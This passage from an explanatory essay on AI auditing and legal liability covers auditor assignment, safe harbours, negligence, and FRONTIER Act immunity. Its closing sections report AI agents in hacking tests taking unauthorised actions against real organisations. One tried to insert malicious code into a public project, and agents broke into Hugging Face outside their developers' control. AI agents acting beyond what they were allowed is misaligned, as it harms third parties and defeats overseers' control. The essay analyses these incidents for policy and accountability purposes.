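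A random draw could also assign a tester with the wrong expertise. A team that specialises in biological weapons may be poor at judging whether a model can break into a computer network. Gujarat could assign auditors at random because they all measured the same pollutants. An AI regulator would need a separate list of testers for each subject, and some might have only two or three names.

Changing auditors every year would waste time, since each new team would have to learn how the developer trains, tests and releases its models. Assignments of three or four years would make this less frequent. The developer would not be allowed to end an assignment early over a critical report, but the regulator could replace an auditor for poor work.

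An assigned auditor might also be slow or expensive, because it would not have to compete for the developer's business. Gujarat fixed the price in advance, and a regulator could add a deadline. Setting a fair price would be harder for AI, because the amount of work can grow as the auditor finds new problems.

Finally, the auditor might have a real conflict of interest, such as shares in a rival developer. The EU lets providers object when the Commission proposes an expert, and other assignment systems could do the same. The regulator should require a specific reason for each objection and decide whether to accept it. If Larkfield could reject five of the six eligible auditors without explanation, it would effectively choose the sixth.

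## Whether outside testing moves responsibility away from the developer

A favourable report from an outside tester can help a developer if the model later does harm, because the developer can show the report to a court, a regulator or the press.

Every law and bill described so far gives the developer the duty to make its model safe, and hiring a tester does not transfer that duty. If the model causes harm, a court decides who is liable, and an outside report may affect its decision. No rules determine whom the public blames, so after a disaster Larkfield, the invented developer, could owe its victims compensation for all their losses and still persuade most newspaper readers that the inspectors had failed.

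### The safe harbour that California dropped

Early versions of California's SB 813 offered a safe harbour to developers that volunteered for certification by an IVO, giving them some protection if somebody later sued over harm from their AI. The IVO would have checked that the company met a heightened standard of care in a particular area, such as children's safety, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight*.

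How much certification protects a developer from liability depends on how the law is drafted. If certification is a complete defence, the victim loses even after proving that the developer was careless. If it only creates a presumption of reasonable care, the victim can still win with good evidence, such as an engineer's email warning that the safeguards did not work.

Fathom, the nonprofit behind the bill, argued in *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* that protection from lawsuits would draw companies into a voluntary scheme and let them innovate with more confidence. A voluntary scheme does need some incentive to join, but this one also makes a certificate from a lenient certifier more valuable. Suppose Larkfield faces a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a $2 billion claim. A complete defence would leave the victims to bear the loss and would be worth $10 million a year to Larkfield,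 which would choose its certifier with that in mind.

SB 813 stalled in 2025. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, told Axios that a refined version would change the type of legal protection. Legislators had removed the protection by the time Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2026, so certification gives a Californian developer no special status in court.

### A clean report as evidence of care

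Without a safe harbour, a victim can sue the developer for negligence. She must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her loss. An outside report is evidence of whether the developer took reasonable care, and a jury may view a developer more favourably if it let experts examine its model and then followed their advice.

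However, the report does not settle the matter. Under the general rule in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, someone who obeys a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. Following industry custom is not a complete defence either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because radios were cheap and useful.

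Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the possible loss, and P is the probability of the loss, or more exactly the amount by which the precaution would reduce it.

A model that an IVO has passed can still fail this test. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a model is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a $1 million filter would halve a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion attack. Larkfield could pass the assessment without the filter. In a negligence case, B is $1 million and P × L is 0.005 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, so leaving out the filter would plainly be careless.

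How much a report helps Larkfield also depends on what it covers. A compliance audit shows that Larkfield kept its promises, but that helps little if the victim complains that the promises were too weak. An adequacy assessment addresses that complaint more directly. But if the assessor recommended a stricter safeguard and Larkfield refused, the report becomes the victim's best evidence, because it proves that Larkfield knew about the problem.

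An outside tester's report may help a developer more against a regulator. California's SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer that repeated the tester's conclusion could cite the report to show that its statement was reasonable, provided it hid nothing from the tester.

### Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had for years let selected Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure, according to a House committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX.

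The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. The FAA certified the plane in 2017. False sensor readings set off the system on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had to pay even though the FAA had certified the 737 MAX. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines, to resolve a federal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. It admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the plane's flight-control system. That November it accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in the second 737 MAX crash.

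The FAA took much of the public blame but was much harder to sue than Boeing. In 1984 the Supreme Court had ruled, in a case about older aircraft, that victims could not claim damages for the agency's decision to check manufacturers' work selectively. Delegated certification left Boeing with the liability and damaged trust in the regulator. A government that approved AI developers' own tests would risk its reputation in the same way.

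### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

An outside review protects a company most when Congress has overridden the state laws under which victims would sue (pre-emption). American medical device law offers two contrasting examples.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected state-law claims by a patient whose catheter had burst during surgery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter in its most thorough review, and Congress had barred states from imposing different requirements on such devices. The court counted a jury's verdict as such a requirement. In 1996, however, it had allowed claims over a pacemaker that had gone through a quicker procedure. The court noted that the thorough review took an average of 1,200 hours, compared with 20 for the quicker one.

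The pre-emption clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026) gives developers less protection. It stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them in areas such as outside auditing. Larkfield might cite *Riegel* and argue that a verdict requiring stricter tests is such an obligation. But the bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and negligence law is one of them.

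Larkfield would also have no official approval to rely on. Zweifel-Keegan pointed out that the bill's June draft depended on private audits and gave no agency a veto over releases. The July version adds emergency orders, which can stop a model but do not approve one. The bill's later sections give developers no safe harbour, and no clause makes a favourable assessment a defence.

Another law could still protect developers. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the privacy group EPIC, opposes some senators' proposal to limit major technology firms' liability and states' power to enforce the law against them.

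### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI. A person who suffers harm does not have to prove negligence, but must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

Compliance with safety rules is only one of the circumstances a court considers when it decides whether a product is defective, so a certificate helps the manufacturer but does not settle the case. If a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the product is defective unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption.

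The one true compliance defence is narrow. The manufacturer escapes liability if the law itself caused the defect, for example by requiring a dangerous design. Larkfield could not use this defence merely because the AI Act had allowed it to release the model. Under the EU's code of practice, the developer still decides whether a risk is acceptable.

Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A clean report from a good tester would support this defence. But the court must consider what experts in general could have discovered, so showing that Larkfield's evaluators missed the flaw would not be enough. If another team had already published a description of the flaw, the defence would probably fail.

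Victims also get help with evidence. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) explains that a defendant facing a plausible claim must disclose relevant evidence, and that a court can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. Larkfield might have to produce test results that it had removed from its public reports.

The directive does not help businesses recover their losses, because only individuals can claim. The Commission proposed similar rules of proof for AI harm more widely but withdrew the proposal in 2025. In Britain, the equivalent product law does not cover software, so most claims would depend on negligence.

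### The breast-implant certifier

When a manufacturer cannot pay compensation, victims seek it from others who can. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold hundreds of thousands of women breast implants, many of which it had filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP collapsed. Its founder later went to prison.

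TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was PIP's notified body, the private certifier that EU law required. It checked PIP's quality system and design documents, usually on visits it announced in advance, and PIP's staff hid evidence of the fraud before the inspectors arrived. TÜV argued that it was also a victim.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body such as TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the implants or inspect the company's business records, but had to act if it saw evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, though in 2020 it held in another case that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients.

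French courts went further. In January 2017 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay €60 million in provisional compensation to 20,000 women, or €3,000 each. In separate proceedings, an appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest civil court set that judgment aside, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent.

PIP was clearly guilty, and certification did not reduce its guilt. TÜV became liable alongside the manufacturer, which mattered because the manufacturer had no money left to pay. The scandal also improved inspections, since EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of such devices at least once every five years.

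### Immunity for licensed verifiers

Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act would bar similar lawsuits against almost every IVO. If an IVO held a federal licence when it assessed a model, nobody could sue it under state or federal law for losses caused when a catastrophic risk from that model materialised.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit, so recklessness is not enough.

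If Larkfield's IVO ran none of the tests in its plan and copied its conclusions from the previous report, an injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. She could not demand the IVO's documents, which might be her only way to prove what it intended, until the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. A warehouse owner who had lost only property could not sue the IVO.

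The immunity has an odd lower limit, because property damage counts as catastrophic only above $1 billion. Read literally, the bill would protect a careless IVO after a $2 billion disaster but perhaps not after one costing $500 million. The bill also does not mention compliance auditors, who would do a simpler job with less protection.

The best argument for immunity is that few competent testers would accept the work without it. An evaluation firm with a few dozen staff could not survive a $2 billion judgment, and insurers would find the risk very hard to price. Full liability would also bring victims little money, since a firm with $50 million of insurance could pay only 2.5% of a $2 billion loss. Assessors who fear lawsuits might also fill their reports with self-protective warnings that are of little use to officials.

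However, immunity removes a reason for an IVO to be careful, and the developer chooses and presumably pays the IVO. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making misrepresentations, but the bill's civil penalties apply to developers. A dishonest IVO could lose its licence, and lying to a federal official is already a crime. A careless IVO would face little risk of consequences unless the under secretary noticed the carelessness.

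A limit on damages would be better than near-total immunity. Congress could make IVOs liable for negligence up to a fixed amount, such as $50 million, and require them to carry insurance for it. Insurers would then have a reason to check the IVO's methods, and victims would receive some compensation. Germany already caps what financial auditors owe for ordinary negligence.

Immunity for IVOs does not protect Larkfield. It may even leave Larkfield worse off, because it covers "all claims" for such losses, which would apparently stop a developer from suing its IVO to recover part of the damages. Larkfield could still blame the IVO in front of a jury. In some states, a jury can assign part of the fault to someone the victim cannot sue, which reduces what the defendant owes. Combining this immunity with a full safe harbour for developers would be much worse for victims, who might then have nobody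 to sue.

### A $2 billion loss, three legal systems

Suppose criminals use Larkfield's model to disable safety equipment at several warehouses. The resulting fires hurt nobody but destroy $1.8 billion worth of companies' property and $200 million worth of nearby homes. Larkfield had passed every outside review the law required.

| | Illinois law, once audits begin | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU law |
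|---|---|---|---|
| Official fine for Larkfield | None if it complied; otherwise up to $1 million for a first violation | None if it complied; otherwise up to $1 million per violation per day | None if it complied; otherwise up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Homeowners' claims against Larkfield | State negligence or product liability law | The same state law | Product Liability Directive, without proof of negligence |
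| Companies' claims against Larkfield | State negligence or product liability law | The same state law | National law, usually with proof of fault |
| Claims against the outside tester | Possible, but hard to win | None against the IVO; possible against the compliance auditor | Depends on national law |

A regulator could impose these fines only for a violation, such as a false statement or a skipped test, and not for the fires themselves. The Illinois maximum for a first violation is only 0.05 per cent of the damage, so the large sums would be at stake in private lawsuits.

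Larkfield would argue that the criminals caused the fires, but it can hardly call the attack unforeseeable when its published frontier AI framework has to address the risk that somebody will use its models for cyberattacks. The victims would still have to show that better safeguards would probably have stopped the attack, and Larkfield might answer that the criminals could have used a rival's model. American courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product, which affects whether victims must prove negligence.

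The Illinois audit law gives auditors no immunity, but a victim would have to persuade a court that the auditor owed a duty to people who had not hired it. American courts have been reluctant to accept such a duty since 1931, when New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for ordinary negligence to a lender who had relied on their work. The warehouse owners would have a weaker claim than the lender, because they probably never read Larkfield's audit.

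In Europe, the homeowners could sue under the new directive only if Larkfield had put the model on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers, importers and some other suppliers liable, but not testers. A claim against an evaluator would depend on national law, as the claims against TÜV did.

### When the test itself causes trouble

Outside testing can also raise a new question of who is responsible, because a model may affect strangers during the test. In July 2026, Britain's AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected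 it. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. It acknowledged that these choices partly enabled the behaviour. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, and AISI's general security monitoring detected the behaviour later.

In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Martin holds AISI responsible because it ran the operation, even though other companies had built the models. He compares AI agents to soldiers whose commander must answer for what they do. This is a sensible starting point, since the tester decides what the agent can reach and when to stop it.

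But the developer shapes how the model behaves once it has that freedom. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic accepted that both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. In later simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 per cent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 30 per cent. If changing the model makes this much difference, the tester's arrangements cannot fully explain what happened.

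Anthropic also described four other incidents, all in hacking evaluations built by one outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. The tester's mistake looks more important in these incidents, though Anthropic had chosen the partner and could have checked the connection.

Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that an AI system cannot be liable in English law because it has no legal personality. The taskforce, an industry-led legal group, focuses on people's decisions, including how well they tested a system. Its statement is not binding, but the law firm Pinsent Masons expects it to influence the courts.

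Someone harmed in such a test could sue for negligence in England. Foreseeability would be central, and UK Human Rights Blog suggests that a first escape might surprise a careful tester but later ones would not. AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The two incidents differed, because AISI had allowed internet access and no agent escaped from its test environment, but a claimant could still argue that the earlier break-in should have prompted AISI to watch its agents more closely.

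Other legal claims do not depend on negligence. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, lists breach of a platform's terms of use and violation of laws against unauthorised computer access. GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms.

Testing agreements should therefore settle who monitors the agents, who can stop a run, and who pays if a third party suffers a loss. AISI has promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Anthropic paused some external hacking tests after the incident and kept a new model out of AISI's pre-release testing, so an accident during one test can reduce outside scrutiny of later models.

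### California sues OpenAI

OpenAI was both developer and tester when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so no outside evaluator shared the responsibility. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. In the complaint, he accuses them of developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about safety, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

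The claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the public shares. Both are much older than SB 53 and apply to all kinds of businesses. They let the state challenge the running of the test itself, whereas SB 53 did not even require OpenAI to report the break-in.

Bonta is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from those practices, and a penalty of $2,500 per defendant for every proven violation of the competition law. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but publicly disclosed only 27. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each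 misled customer as a violation instead, and a million misled customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who listed independent reports among the company's efforts to understand and fix the problem. Those reports may help OpenAI show that it acted responsibly after the attack, but they are weaker evidence that it took care beforehand, which is what much of the lawsuit is about.

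Outside findings can also help the state. METR published its report on the agents' behaviour in August, after examining OpenAI's records, and the attorney general could use it in court. A company that expects prosecutors to read such a report has a reason to give the next investigator less access, unless the law requires it to cooperate.
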